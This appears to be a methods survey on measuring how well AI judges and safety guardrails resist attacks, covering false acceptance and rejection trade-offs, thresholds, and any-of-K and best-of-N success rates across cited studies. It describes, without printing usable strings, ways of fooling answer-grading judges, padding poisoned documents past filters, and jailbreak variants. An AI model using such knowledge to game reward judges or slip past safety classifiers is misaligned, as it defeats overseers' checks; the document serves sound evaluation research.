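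Zhao and colleagues had to rule out a bias towards NO in the judges they trained, because they had added 20,000 training examples that were all labelled NO. Their 7-billion-parameter judge falsely accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average, compared with 12.6% for the ordinary Qwen2.5 model of that size. It also agreed better with human labels, with a kappa of 0.90 compared with 0.80.

### Defences that cost correct verdicts

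In the AdvJudge-Zero study, Li and colleagues trained several hardened versions of Omni-Judge, an open judge for mathematical answers. The versions differed in which attack strings their training data included. The researchers sorted the strings into nine classes and then tested each version with 572 strings from other model families.

| Strings used in training | False acceptance | Correct answers accepted |
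|---|---|---|
| None (original judge) | 30.42% | 100% |
| 5, from five classes | 1.25% | 83.5% |
| 10, from all nine classes | 3.99% | 100% |
| 20 | 12.50% | 100% |
| 50 | 99.92% | 100% |

The version trained on five strings ranks first if false acceptance is the only metric, but it also rejects about one in six correct answers. Its false acceptance rate is 2.7 percentage points lower than the ten-string version's, and its false rejection rate is 16.5 points higher.

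The 100% figures may be too high. The correct answers in the test had the same format as those in the training data, so the figures don't show how often the hardened judges would accept a correct answer written in another way. Li and colleagues also trained each of these versions only once, and another run might give different rates.

RobustJudge contains a similar case. Li, Xu and colleagues tested its eight defences on judges of machine translation. Without a defence, 59.7% of attacks succeeded. Re-tokenization, which splits the text into different units before the judge reads it, reduced this to 16.8%, the lowest rate of any defence. But it kept only 29.7% of "benign utility", which for this defence measures how well the judge's scores on clean inputs are preserved. A detector that asks a language model whether the input is an attack reduced attack success to 27.3% but let through only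 66.7% of benign inputs. Three defences that change only the judge's prompt kept more than 92% of benign utility but did not reduce attack success.

The study scores each defence by averaging the remaining attack success and the lost utility, so lower is better. The detector has the best score, 30.3%. But a judge with no defence loses no utility, so it would score 59.7% / 2 = 29.9%, slightly better than the detector. This gap is much smaller than the variation between translation directions, but with equal weights, none of the eight defences is clearly worth using. To justify using one, you would have to consider successful attacks worse than lost utility.

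The measured rate of false rejection also depends on which good cases a test contains. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes training Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, on harmful requests. The training raised the share of new harmful requests it caught from 5% to 99%. It then wrongly rejected only 1.0% of plainly worded harmless prompts, but its false rejection rate on indirectly worded ones had risen from 0.5% to 38.3%. Adding harmless examples to the training data reduced that rate to 1.3%, and the classifier still caught 90.5% of the harmful requests. However, it rejected 29.6% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of safe prompts that look dangerous, compared with 1.6% before any of this training.

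A false rejection rate can even be low because of how the test images were chosen. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) discusses an earlier study that reported a rate of 0.0% to 0.4% after its researchers used the guardrail under test to choose the harmless images. This was reasonable because it isolates the effect of the attack, but the low rate then results from the selection and doesn't measure how often the guardrail rejects harmless images in general.

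### Thresholds and operating points

Many classifiers output a score, *s*, and compare it with a threshold, *τ*. If a higher score means greater risk, the classifier rejects an input when *s* > *τ*. Raising the threshold makes it accept more inputs, both harmless and harmful, so false rejections fall and false acceptances rise. Lowering it does the reverse. The pair of error rates at a particular threshold is called the operating point.

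Judges that answer YES or NO can have a threshold too. Anyone with access to the "No" and "Yes" scores used in the AdvJudge-Zero study could make the judge stricter or more lenient, without retraining it, by setting a cut-off other than zero for the difference between the two scores.

Two classifiers at their default settings may therefore differ mainly in how cautious they are. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, while two other guardrails rejected fewer: GradSafe rejected three and JBShield rejected one. The paper attributes the lower numbers to more permissive rules rather than to better guardrails.

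Comparing robustness at a fixed false rejection rate removes this difference. The tester picks a tolerable rate, such as 5%, and sets each classifier's threshold to reject 5% of a separate set of good cases. The tester then keeps the thresholds fixed while running the attacks and counting false acceptances.

In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) show how much the threshold can matter. They study filters that protect a language model from poisoned documents, which attackers plant in a collection the model searches. At its normal threshold, a filter they trained caught every poisoned document in a medical collection. When they padded the poisoned documents with shuffled words to match the length of the clean ones, the filter missed 98.6% of them at that threshold and 32.1% at a threshold that rejected 5% of clean documents.

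AUROC, a common summary measure, did not show the failure at the normal threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. It was 0.953 for the padded documents because most of them still scored higher than most clean documents, even though they had dropped below the cut-off. A developer can use the 32.1% to see what a better threshold could achieve, and a user can use the 98.6% to see what the filter did as configured. Of the 21 published evaluations of such defences that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 did not report a false rejection rate at the threshold in use.

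Thresholds also need rechecking when the underlying model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) keeps a guardrail's threshold fixed through a model update and counts the guardrail as damaged if its false rejections at least double or at least halve. Counting a fall as damage makes sense because a guardrail that suddenly rejects fewer harmless inputs has probably become more lenient towards harmful ones too.

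### A worked example with real traffic

Suppose filter A, at its default threshold, accepts 20% of harmful replies under attack and rejects 10% of harmless ones, while filter B accepts 30% and rejects 2%. A looks more robust, but raising its threshold until it also rejects only 2% of harmless replies makes it accept 45% of harmful ones under attack. B is therefore more robust at the same false rejection rate.

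An operator who can tolerate more false rejections might still prefer A at its default threshold. That depends on how many harmful replies there are in the traffic. For 10,000 replies, the two default settings give these numbers of errors:

| Harmful share | Filter | Harmful replies let through | Harmless replies blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | A | 20 | 990 |
| 1% | B | 30 | 198 |
| 20% | A | 400 | 800 |
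| 20% | B | 600 | 160 |

When 1% of replies are harmful, choosing A over B stops ten more harmful replies and blocks 792 more harmless ones, or about 79 for each additional harmful reply stopped. When 20% are harmful, that number falls to 3.2 because the mix of cases is different, although the error rates are the same.

In general, let *π* be the share of bad cases, and let *c*(FA) and *c*(FR) be the costs of one false acceptance and one false rejection. The expected cost per case is

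*π* × false acceptance rate × *c*(FA) + (1 − *π*) × false rejection rate × *c*(FR).

The same formula applies to the hardened versions of Omni-Judge. If half the answers are wrong, the five-string version is the better choice only if a false acceptance is more than about six times as harmful as a false rejection. If one answer in ten is wrong, it must be more than 54 times as harmful. Both thresholds assume that every wrong answer comes with the best of the 572 attack strings, which favors the five-string version.

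### How restyling and attacks move both errors

*Know Thy Judge*, by Eiras and colleagues, reports both errors for four open safety judges released in 2024. The researchers took 50 harmful and 50 harmless chatbot replies from an existing collection with human labels and had a language model rewrite each reply as a bullet list, a news report and a story. New human labels for the rewritten replies matched the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had hardly changed the correct verdicts.

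The story style had the largest effect:

| Judge | False acceptance: original → story | False rejection: original → story |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% |

For the first three judges, the change resembles a move to a more lenient threshold. But these judges also became less accurate overall, by 8, 7 and 2 percentage points, which makes the change harder to correct than a shift in threshold alone. Each percentage in the table is based on 50 replies, so the HarmBench classifier's 24-point rise represents 12 replies. WildGuard's loss of accuracy represents two replies out of 100.

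The researchers then added text to the replies to mislead the judges, leaving the harmful content in place. When they added a long harmless passage to the end, WildGuard labelled all 100 replies safe, including the 50 harmful ones. Its false rejection rate therefore fell from 12% to 0%, which would make the judge look better under attack if false rejection were the only metric reported.

The same passage lowered ShieldGemma's false acceptance rate from 50% to 28% and slightly lowered its false rejection rate. But harmless text at both the start and the end raised its false acceptance rate to 90%. An attack that defeats one judge can make another more accurate, so a low false acceptance rate under a single attack is weak evidence of robustness.

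### Both errors in newer benchmarks

*Who Judges the Judges?* reports both rates for seven judges on its Chinese safety benchmark, using 35,508 replies to attacked queries. The attacks targeted the chatbots that wrote the replies, so the benchmark tests judging under difficult conditions rather than resistance to attempts to fool the judge. Qwen3Guard has a third verdict, "disputed", so the paper scores it twice, counting that verdict first as safe and then as unsafe.

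| Judge | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 36.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3Guard, disputed = unsafe | 39.8% | 14.9% |
| MD-Judge | 53.2% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, disputed = safe | 54.6% | 6.8% |
| PolyGuard | 56.5% | 68.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56.9% | 8.1% |
| NeMo Guard | 74.3% | 5.7% |
| WildGuard | 76.9% | 3.1% |

PolyGuard and Llama Guard 4 are almost tied on false acceptance, but PolyGuard rejects more than eight times as many safe replies. It flags safe replies more often than unsafe ones. On three of the role-playing attacks, it flagged at least 98.7% of the safe replies, so its high detection rate there is very little evidence that it can tell unsafe replies from safe ones.

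With both columns, readers can also rank some evaluators without deciding how much each error matters. MD-Judge has lower rates of both errors than Llama Guard 4, so it is the better choice on these cases whatever the share of unsafe replies. The choice between YuFeng-XGuard and WildGuard depends on that share and on how much each error matters.

These false rejections are all of safe replies to risky queries, and the benchmark has no ordinary queries. The false rejection rate can be very different on ordinary queries. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guardrail models on both prompts and replies, with safe prompts taken from real conversations. On prompts, the 8-billion-parameter version of PolyGuard had the best balance of any model, falsely rejecting 9.1% of safe prompts and falsely accepting 9.6% of unsafe ones.

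TRACE reports results by attack type only as F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe items that are flagged). F1 can reward a classifier for rejecting everything. About 57% of the prompts in TRACE are unsafe, so a classifier that flagged every prompt would have a precision of 57%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 73%. Six of the 18 guardrail models scored lower than that on prompts.

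## What does it mean to count a case as broken if any of many attacks works?

When researchers test an evaluator with several attacks, they can combine the results into an any-of-K rate, which counts a case as broken if at least one of the K attacks succeeds on it. This rate is never lower than the success rate of the best single attack, and it can be far higher, because attacks that each break a few cases may together break nearly all of them.

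### Three summaries of the same attacks

Let *s(i, j)* be 1 if attack *j* succeeds on case *i* and 0 if it fails, with *n* cases in the count. The success rate of attack *j* alone is *r(j)*, the average of *s(i, j)* over the cases. Three summaries are common:

- mean rate = average of *r(j)* over the K attacks
- worst single attack = largest *r(j)*
- any-of-K rate = average over the cases of the largest *s(i, j)* for each case

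"Worst" means worst for the evaluator. The last two summaries both take a maximum over attacks, but the worst single attack is chosen once and applied to every case, while the any-of-K rate lets the attack differ from case to case.

In the twenty-answer example, the three attacks flip three, four and two of the sixteen answers that the judge had correctly rejected. Attacks 1 and 2 both flip A2 and B1, so the nine flips affect seven different answers.

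| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rate | (3 + 4 + 2) / (3 × 16) | 18.75% |
| Worst single attack | 4 / 16 | 25% |
| Any-of-three rate | 7 / 16 | 43.75% |

Each number is the success rate of a different kind of attacker. Someone who picks one of the three attacks at random for each answer succeeds 18.75% of the time on average. Someone who tests all three in advance and uses the best one on every answer succeeds 25% of the time. To reach 43.75%, the attacker must be able to find out which attack works on each answer.

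Robust accuracy uses the same counting rule as the any-of-K rate, since it counts an answer only if the verdict is correct under every attack. In this example, robust accuracy is 80% × (1 − 43.75%) = 45%, or nine answers out of twenty.

### How overlap between attacks changes the rate

Readers often have only the rates of the single attacks. Those rates don't determine the any-of-K rate, but they do limit it:

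largest *r(j)* ≤ any-of-K rate ≤ sum of all *r(j)*, or 100% if the sum is larger.

The any-of-K rate equals the lower limit if the weaker attacks succeed only on cases where the strongest one also succeeds, and the upper limit if no two attacks succeed on the same case. In the example, the lower limit is 25% and the upper limit is 18.75% + 25% + 12.5% = 56.25%.

If the attacks succeeded independently of each other, the expected rate would be one minus the chance that all of them fail:

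1 − (1 − 0.1875)(1 − 0.25)(1 − 0.125) = 46.7%.

The actual 43.75% is close to this only because two departures from independence nearly cancel out. Attacks 1 and 2 share two answers, more than the 0.75 expected by chance. Attack 3 shares none with either, which is fewer than expected by chance.

For real evaluators, assuming that attacks succeed independently will usually overestimate the share of cases broken by at least one attack, because some cases are easier to flip than others whatever the attack. Suppose half the cases never flip and each attack has a 50% chance of flipping each of the others. Each attack then has a 25% success rate, and ten independent attacks with that rate would break 94% of cases. The true any-of-ten rate is just under 50%, and adding more attacks of this kind can't raise it above 50%.

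### When the mean and the worst attack disagree

In their study of answers without content, Zhao and colleagues summarize each judge's results with the mean and the highest of its fifty false acceptance rates.

| Judge | Mean | Highest single rate |
|---|---|---|
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |

General-Verifier, an open model specialised for grading answers, looks more robust than GPT-4o by the mean success rate of the ten attack responses but much less robust by the highest rate, because its failures are concentrated in a few responses. On AIME, one response gets past it 87.0% of the time and another 50.5%, while none of the other eight exceeds 5.7%. GPT-4o has moderate rates for many of the ten.

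The mean is easy to lower without improving the judge. Adding ten more responses that never work would halve both means and leave the highest rates unchanged.

The highest rate has a weakness too, because it comes from a single pairing of response and dataset. For General-Verifier that is a stock phrase on AIME, and for GPT-4o a different phrase on GSM8K. It is not an any-of-ten rate, for which the published rates only give limits on each dataset:

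| Dataset | General-Verifier, any of ten | GPT-4o, any of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR | 27% to 46% | 29% to 100% |
| NaturalReasoning | 29% to 61% | 41% to 100% |
| GSM8K | 53% to 94% | 54% to 100% |
| MATH | 67% to 100% | 43% to 100% |
| AIME | 87% to 100% | 15% to 36% |

The limits show which judge has the higher any-of-ten rate on AIME, but on the other four datasets, either judge could have the higher rate.

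The highest success rate among many attacks also tends to be too high when the test is small, because the attack with the highest rate is often one that got lucky. If 100 attacks each had a true success rate of 10% and researchers tried them on 50 cases, the best would typically appear to succeed on about 22%. The datasets that Zhao and colleagues used are large enough that luck has little effect on their figures. In smaller studies, researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the best attack on one set of cases and measuring its success rate on another.

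### Why researchers on image classifiers adopted the any-of-K rate

The any-of-K rate was common in tests of image classifiers before researchers applied it to AI judges. Those tests slightly change an image's pixels to try to make the classifier give the wrong label. Papers proposing a defence often reported its error rate under each attack, or the highest of those rates. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, argued that neither was good evidence that a defence works. He recommended choosing the most successful attack for each image before averaging over images, a method he called attack bundling.

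His simplest example has two images and two attacks that each break a different image. The highest single rate is 50%, but the bundled rate is 100%. With *n* images and *n* such attacks, the highest single rate is 1/*n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows, while the bundled rate stays at 100%.

The reasoning comes from computer security. An attacker will use whatever works, so a defence that holds against nine attacks and fails against the tenth has failed. Of the three summaries, the bundled rate is the closest to this worst case, but it is still only a lower bound on an ideal attacker's success rate, because researchers can't try every possible attack.

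*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for such tests, also recommends the per-example rate, partly because this rate prevents inconclusive comparisons in which defence A does better against attack X and defence B does better against attack Y. *A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis* (2019) objected to a testing platform that ranked defences by their average performance over all attacks. The platform also averaged over attacks with different limits on what the attacker may change, which the critique called "completely uninformative".

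*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard test that combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if at least one succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 defended models without random components. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

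Most of that difference came from using better attacks rather than from combining them. The table shows robust accuracy for three of the models, from papers by Carmon and colleagues, Wang and Zhang, and Xiao and colleagues. Lower figures mean more successful attacks.

| Origin of the model | Mean over four attacks | Best single attack | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.0% | 59.54% | 59.53% |
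| Wang and Zhang | 47.0% | 31.19% | 29.35% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 43.0% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

Across all 49 models, combining the four attacks never brought robust accuracy more than 2.2 points below the result of the best single attack. Averaging the four results is much less informative. On the model from Xiao and colleagues, one attack found nothing, and including it in the average hides how easily another attack broke the model. The best single attack also differed from model to model, so running only one of the four would sometimes have missed a serious weakness.

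*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) then used AutoAttack for a public leaderboard, which covered more than 120 evaluations by the paper's later version. The paper defines robust accuracy as the share of inputs that a model labels correctly under every permitted change. These changes are small enough that the right label should stay the same. Any set of attacks tests only some of them, so the measured figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. If someone finds a stronger attack on a model, the leaderboard lists the lower result in a separate column.

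To save computing time, AutoAttack runs each later attack only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. This doesn't affect the share of images that at least one of the four attacks breaks, but it means nobody can work out from the results the later attacks' success rates on the full set of images, or how often they break the same images as other attacks.

RobustBench also has a section for ordinary image damage, the kind that can occur without an attacker, where it reports the average over damage types and severities. Nobody is choosing the damage to fool the classifier, so the average is a more sensible summary than the worst case. The same applies to an evaluator whose inputs vary accidentally in wording.

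*VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardized benchmark of its kind, so the any-of-K convention is still current for image classifiers. But the convention takes the worst case only over attacks. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a robust accuracy of 90% is still an average over images and doesn't show which ones are easiest to attack.

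### How the rate grows with the number of strings

For image classifiers, the any-of-K rate is usually close to the rate of the best attack, because each attack searches through many possible changes to every image. A fixed string is only one candidate, so combining hundreds of strings can raise the rate much more than combining four image attacks.

In the AdvJudge-Zero study, Li and colleagues report this growth for one pairing, Llama-3.3-70B on MATH. They ranked the strings by how many prompts each flips, then calculated the any-of-K rate for the top K. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the average gain per string added since the previous row.

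| Strings (K) | Any-of-K rate | Gain per added string |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.7% | 32.7 points |
| 2 | 44.1% | 11.4 points |
| 5 | 55.7% | 3.9 points |
| 10 | 61.5% | 1.2 points |
| 20 | 65.6% | 0.41 points |
| 50 | 69.7% | 0.14 points |
| 70 | 71.0% | 0.07 points |
| 936 (all) | 99.85% | 0.03 points |

If ten strings each succeeded as often as the first, and did so independently, together they would flip 98% of prompts. The top ten flip 61.5%, partly because their successes overlap and perhaps also because the lower-ranked strings are weaker.

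The rate seems to level off at about 71% and then reaches 99.85% with the full pool of 936 strings. Li and colleagues explain that the top strings flip largely the same prompts, while the many weaker strings flip prompts that the top ones miss. That must account for at least part of the increase. Between 50 and 70 strings, the rate was rising by a little under three points for each doubling of the pool, and at that pace it would have reached only slightly more than 80% with 936 strings. There are no published values between 70 and 936 strings, so it is unclear where the rest of the increase occurs.

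On the same judge and dataset, the ten strings that Zhao and colleagues picked by hand have an any-of-K rate of 67.99%, compared with 99.85% for the discovered pool. However, the pool has almost 94 times as many strings. Its top ten strings flip 61.5% of prompts and its top twenty flip 65.6%, both below the rate for the hand-picked ten.

This reversal depends on combining two tables from slightly different tests. The curve uses 12,000 prompts, while the main MATH results use at most 11,400. If the smaller set is part of the larger one, the difference in size can't explain the reversal. Even if the top ten had failed on all 600 extra prompts, their rate on the remaining 11,400 would be 64.7%.

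The ranking rule is a more serious limitation, because the strings that individually flip the most prompts tend to flip the same ones. It would be better to start with the best string and keep adding whichever one flips the most new prompts. Ten strings chosen this way might well beat the hand-picked ten. The curve also covers only one of the study's 24 judge-dataset pairs, so the comparison doesn't show that hand-picked strings are stronger in general, though it does show that the gap between 99.85% and 67.99% is mostly due to pool size.

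A larger pool doesn't guarantee a higher rate either. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, the ten hand-picked strings reach 99.16%, while the entire discovered pool reaches only 69.34%.

The study's headline result is an any-of-K rate above 90% in 22 of the 24 pairs. The median rate for a single string is much lower, at 30.3%, and the mean is 37.6%. A quarter of the strings exceed 63.2%, and a tenth exceed 80.7%. The single-string figures cover 156,504 strings on a different set of 22 pairs, because Li and colleagues left out two pairs in which too few single strings had flipped a verdict.

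The 30.3% median and the any-of-K rates above 90% are both correct. The median describes one typical string from the pools. Every string in those pools had already flipped at least one verdict during the search, so an arbitrary short response would probably flip fewer. The any-of-K rate describes an attacker who can use the whole pool and knows which string to use on each prompt. Li and colleagues call their test a worst-case diagnostic and don't offer it as an estimate of how often a model in training would fool the judge.

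The limits on the any-of-K rate can also show when two studies have not run the same test. Both studies tried the ten hand-picked strings on Qwen2.5-7B with questions from Multi-subject RLVR. Zhao and colleagues found that the most successful string fooled the judge 15.7% of the time, but Li and colleagues report that at least one of the ten did so only 13.78% of the time. This would be impossible on identical questions and settings, since the any-of-ten rate can't be lower than the rate of any one string. The studies must therefore differ in some other way, such as the sample of questions or how they ran the judge.

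### Measuring the spread between settings of one attack

The choice between mean, worst and any-of-K also arises within a single attack if it has adjustable settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, examine this for jailbreaks. Papers often report the success rate of one setting, and later papers treat it as the strength of the attack as a whole. Maple and colleagues propose two additional measures:

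Variant Sensitivity Measure = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate

Union Coverage = requests on which at least one setting succeeds / all requests

The first is 0 if every setting works equally well, and it approaches 1 if the best setting is far above the average. The second is an any-of-K rate in which each setting counts as an attack.

They tested two kinds of jailbreak on small open chat models with 100 harmful requests, and used a classifier to label which attempts succeeded. In one attack, a second model rewrites the request over several rounds, and they tried three instruction templates at three different numbers of rounds. The other attack encodes the request, and they tried six values for each of two parameters.

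| Attack and target | Settings | Best | Mean | Variant Sensitivity | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| Encoding, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Encoding, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

On Mistral-7B, the encoding attack's best setting succeeds about five times as often as the average setting, and every request is broken by at least one of the 36 settings. On Llama-3.1-8B, 43% of requests are broken by at least one setting, but the best single setting breaks only 17%, so that rate alone makes the model look fairly safe.

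Maple and colleagues argue that the best rate is not all that matters, even if an attacker will use the best setting, because the attacker can switch settings when the first one fails. They agree that the best rate correctly describes the strongest single setting, but say that a defender who guards only against that setting will miss requests that other settings break.

Both measures depend on which settings the researchers include, but the Variant Sensitivity Measure depends on this much more than Union Coverage does. On Mistral-7B, the six settings that use the encoding attack's most effective value for one parameter had success rates between 49% and 81%. If the researchers had tested only those six, the Variant Sensitivity Measure would have been 0.19 instead of 0.80, and Union Coverage would have been 95% instead of 100%. Most of the other thirty settings had rates near zero, and including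 them made the attack look far more erratic. A published value is therefore hard to interpret without a full list of the settings.

It is also unclear how much of the gain in coverage comes from differences between settings. With one round of rewriting, the three templates succeed on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and at least one succeeds on 48%. If three attempts with those rates were independent, at least one would succeed on 49% of requests. The rewriting probably involves some randomness, so trying one template three times might have produced a similar gain.

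### The problem of an unlimited pool

Adding an attack can never lower the any-of-K rate. With image classifiers, the limit on pixel changes defines what the attacker may do, and trying more attacks gives a better estimate of robustness within that limit. Short strings have no comparable limit, so researchers can keep adding them, and many very weak strings can together produce a high rate. If 936 strings each flipped 0.5% of prompts independently, the any-of-K rate would be 99.1%, even though each one would be almost useless alone.

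An any-of-K rate can underestimate what an attacker with unlimited attempts could achieve, because the pool doesn't contain every possible string. It can also overestimate the success rate of an attacker who gets one attempt per case and no feedback.

Goodfellow discusses this second situation. Bundling assumes that the attacker can try many attacks on a case before committing to one. That may be false if the service bans accounts that appear to be experimenting, or if the attacker sees the input too late to test anything. If the model's output is partly random, an attack that worked in testing may still fail when the attacker uses it. An attacker with a private copy of the model can avoid the bans by experimenting on it, so the assumption is more reasonable for open judges than for ones that only their owner can run.

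*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* explains that an attacker who may change an image without limit should always reach 100% success, so the success rate carries no information. It recommends reporting how large a change was necessary, or setting a limit and counting any attack that exceeds it as a failed attack. When the attacks are strings, the number tried could replace the size of the change. On MATH, Llama-3.3-70B accepts wrong answers on half the prompts after between two and five of the top-ranked strings. This number would distinguish it from a judge that needed 500 strings to reach the same point, even if both ended up near 100%.

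Fixing K makes rates more comparable only if the selection rule is also the same. The ten strongest strings, ten random ones and ten chosen to cover as many prompts as possible can give very different results. Ten near-copies of one string count as ten attacks but may break almost no cases beyond those the first one breaks, which is why the checklist also warns against using many nearly identical attacks.

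### Spurious successes in large pools

A larger pool also creates more chances to count something that isn't an attack. Li and colleagues ran one search directly against Omni-Judge and found 526 strings that changed a verdict to acceptance. Of these, 491 contained the reference answer to at least one of the 50 test questions, and the judge is right to accept a string on a question whose answer it contains. Each of the other 35 strings flipped the verdict on only one prompt.

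Before this check, the search seemed to have found hundreds of ways to fool the judge. Afterward, 35 strings remained, and each flipped only one of the 50 prompts, a success rate of 2%. The share of prompts flipped by at least one string could still be anywhere from 2%, if all the strings flipped the same prompt, to 70%, if each flipped a different one.

Removing a string entirely because it contains one question's answer can discard real attacks, since the same string may fool the judge on other questions. Excluding only the pairings where the string contains that question's answer is more accurate, and Li and colleagues did this in their test with wrong solutions. Their main text doesn't mention such an exclusion for the headline rates. The problem is probably smaller there, because only about 4% of the strings from general-purpose models contained any of 200 reference answers, mostly as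 single digits. But a few such strings could still raise an any-of-K rate, because a string with the right digit counts as a success on every question with that answer.

The same problem affects jailbreak tests if the classifier that scores the replies makes mistakes. If it wrongly counted 1% of harmless replies as successes, and these errors were independent, 36 failed attempts per request would produce at least one apparent success on 30% of requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting, for each request, several replies that the classifier counts as successes, instead of stopping at the first.

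## How does allowing repeated attempts change the attack success rate?

An attack that rarely works can still have a high success rate if researchers allow many attempts per case and count the case as a success when any attempt works. The one-attempt rate is the average chance that a single attempt works. The best-of-N rate is the share of cases on which at least one of N attempts with the same attack works. Papers call both the attack success rate.

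Suppose researchers make ten attempts on each of 100 harmful requests, and 60 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread over 40 requests. The attack succeeds in 6% of attempts and on 40% of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that "attack success rate" suggests the share of attacks that succeed, while papers generally report the share of goals achieved, where a goal might be getting a chatbot to comply with a particular request. Researchers can therefore raise the rate by allowing more attempts at each goal, without improving the attack.

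Most of the evidence on repeated attempts comes from studies that attack chat models and use a judge to score the replies. The same arithmetic applies when the judge itself is the target.

### Why the average chance of success is not enough

Let *p(i)* be the chance that one attempt on case *i* succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − *p(i)*)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

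1 − (1 − *p(i)*)^N.

A 1% chance per attempt becomes 63% over 100 attempts. The best-of-N rate is the average of this expression over all cases, and the order of the steps matters. Averaging *p(i)* first and then applying the formula gives the right answer only if every case is equally hard. These three sets of cases all have a one-attempt rate of 20%:

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
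|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 on every case | 20% | 89% | nearly 100% |
| 0.4 on half the cases, 0 on the rest | 20% | 49.7% | 50% |
| 1 on a fifth of the cases, 0 on the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Repeated success on an easy case adds nothing, because the case already counts as broken. For a given one-attempt rate *a*, the best-of-N rate is therefore highest when all cases are equally hard and lowest when each case either always or never breaks:

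*a* ≤ best-of-N rate ≤ 1 − (1 − *a*)^N.

These limits are usually too far apart to be useful. With *a* = 20% and ten attempts, they are 20% and 89%.

Researchers who log every attempt can get a better estimate of the success rate over repeated attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an estimator that comes from tests of code generation. If *c* of *n* logged attempts on a case succeeded, the estimated chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is one minus the share of all possible selections of *N* logged attempts that contain no success. With one success in ten attempts, half of all selections of five include it, so the estimate is 50%. Putting the observed 10% success rate into the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* would give only 41%.

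This estimator needs at least N logged attempts. To predict the result of 1,000 attempts from 100, one could estimate each request's success chance and apply the formula, but a request with no success in 100 attempts would get an estimated chance of zero and be predicted never to break. Feng and colleagues tested this method with three attacks, two chat models, two judges and 159 harmful requests, and its predictions were off by 12.0 percentage points on average. They reduced the error to 1.7 points by assuming that the success chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, the share of unbroken requests eventually shrinks in proportion to N^(−*α*). When fewer requests have a success chance close to zero, *α* is larger and the unbroken share falls faster. With *α* = 0.5, ten times as many attempts reduce the share to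 about a third of its previous value.

The ranking of attacks can depend on the number of attempts allowed (N), because attacks differ in how their chances of success vary across requests. With one attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM, which appends text written by a specially trained model, succeeded more often than an attack that randomly alters letters and capitalization. By 15 attempts, the random alterations had overtaken it. They had still failed on 16.7% of requests after 200 attempts and 7.4% after 1,000, compared with 33.1% and 24.8% for ADV-LLM. In those extra 800 attempts, the random alterations succeeded on more than half of their remaining requests, and ADV-LLM on only a quarter.

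### Resubmitting work to an evaluator

When the evaluator is the target, *p(i)* is the chance that it gives the wrong verdict on case *i* in a single run. Two judges can both have a false acceptance rate of 3% on one run but differ in how much repeated attempts help an attacker. If a judge has a 3% chance of accepting each wrong answer on each run, someone who can submit the same wrong answer 20 times has a 46% chance of getting it accepted at least once. If the judge always accepts the same 3% of wrong answers and always rejects the others, resubmitting gains nothing.

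Feng and colleagues note that running a judge repeatedly can have much the same effect as sampling more replies from a chat model. How much this helps an attacker depends on how much the verdicts vary. Even at temperature 0, identical runs can disagree, as Weng and colleagues found with their safety judges. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 ordinary prompts to two commercial models ten times each at temperature 0. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Differently worded replies can contain the same verdict, so these figures probably overstate how often a judge's verdict would change.

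An operator can stop an author from getting a new verdict by resubmitting the same text if it stores and reuses the first verdict. This doesn't stop an author who rewords the text between attempts, which can work even on a deterministic judge.

If the judge's verdicts serve as rewards in training, both the one-attempt rate and the best-of-N rate matter. The average reward for wrong answers depends on the one-attempt rate. But a model that writes many answers to the same question may need only one accepted wrong answer to start learning to exploit the judge's mistake, so the best-of-N rate is probably a better guide to whether the model will find a weakness during training.

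### Best of 392 against a single output

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of two attacks that had very different numbers of attempts. It comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation. The attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how a chat model picks its words. Huang and colleagues tried 49 settings and sampled eight replies with each, for a total of 392 replies per request. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and a judge decided whether it succeeded. The success rate on Llama 2 13B Chat was 89%.

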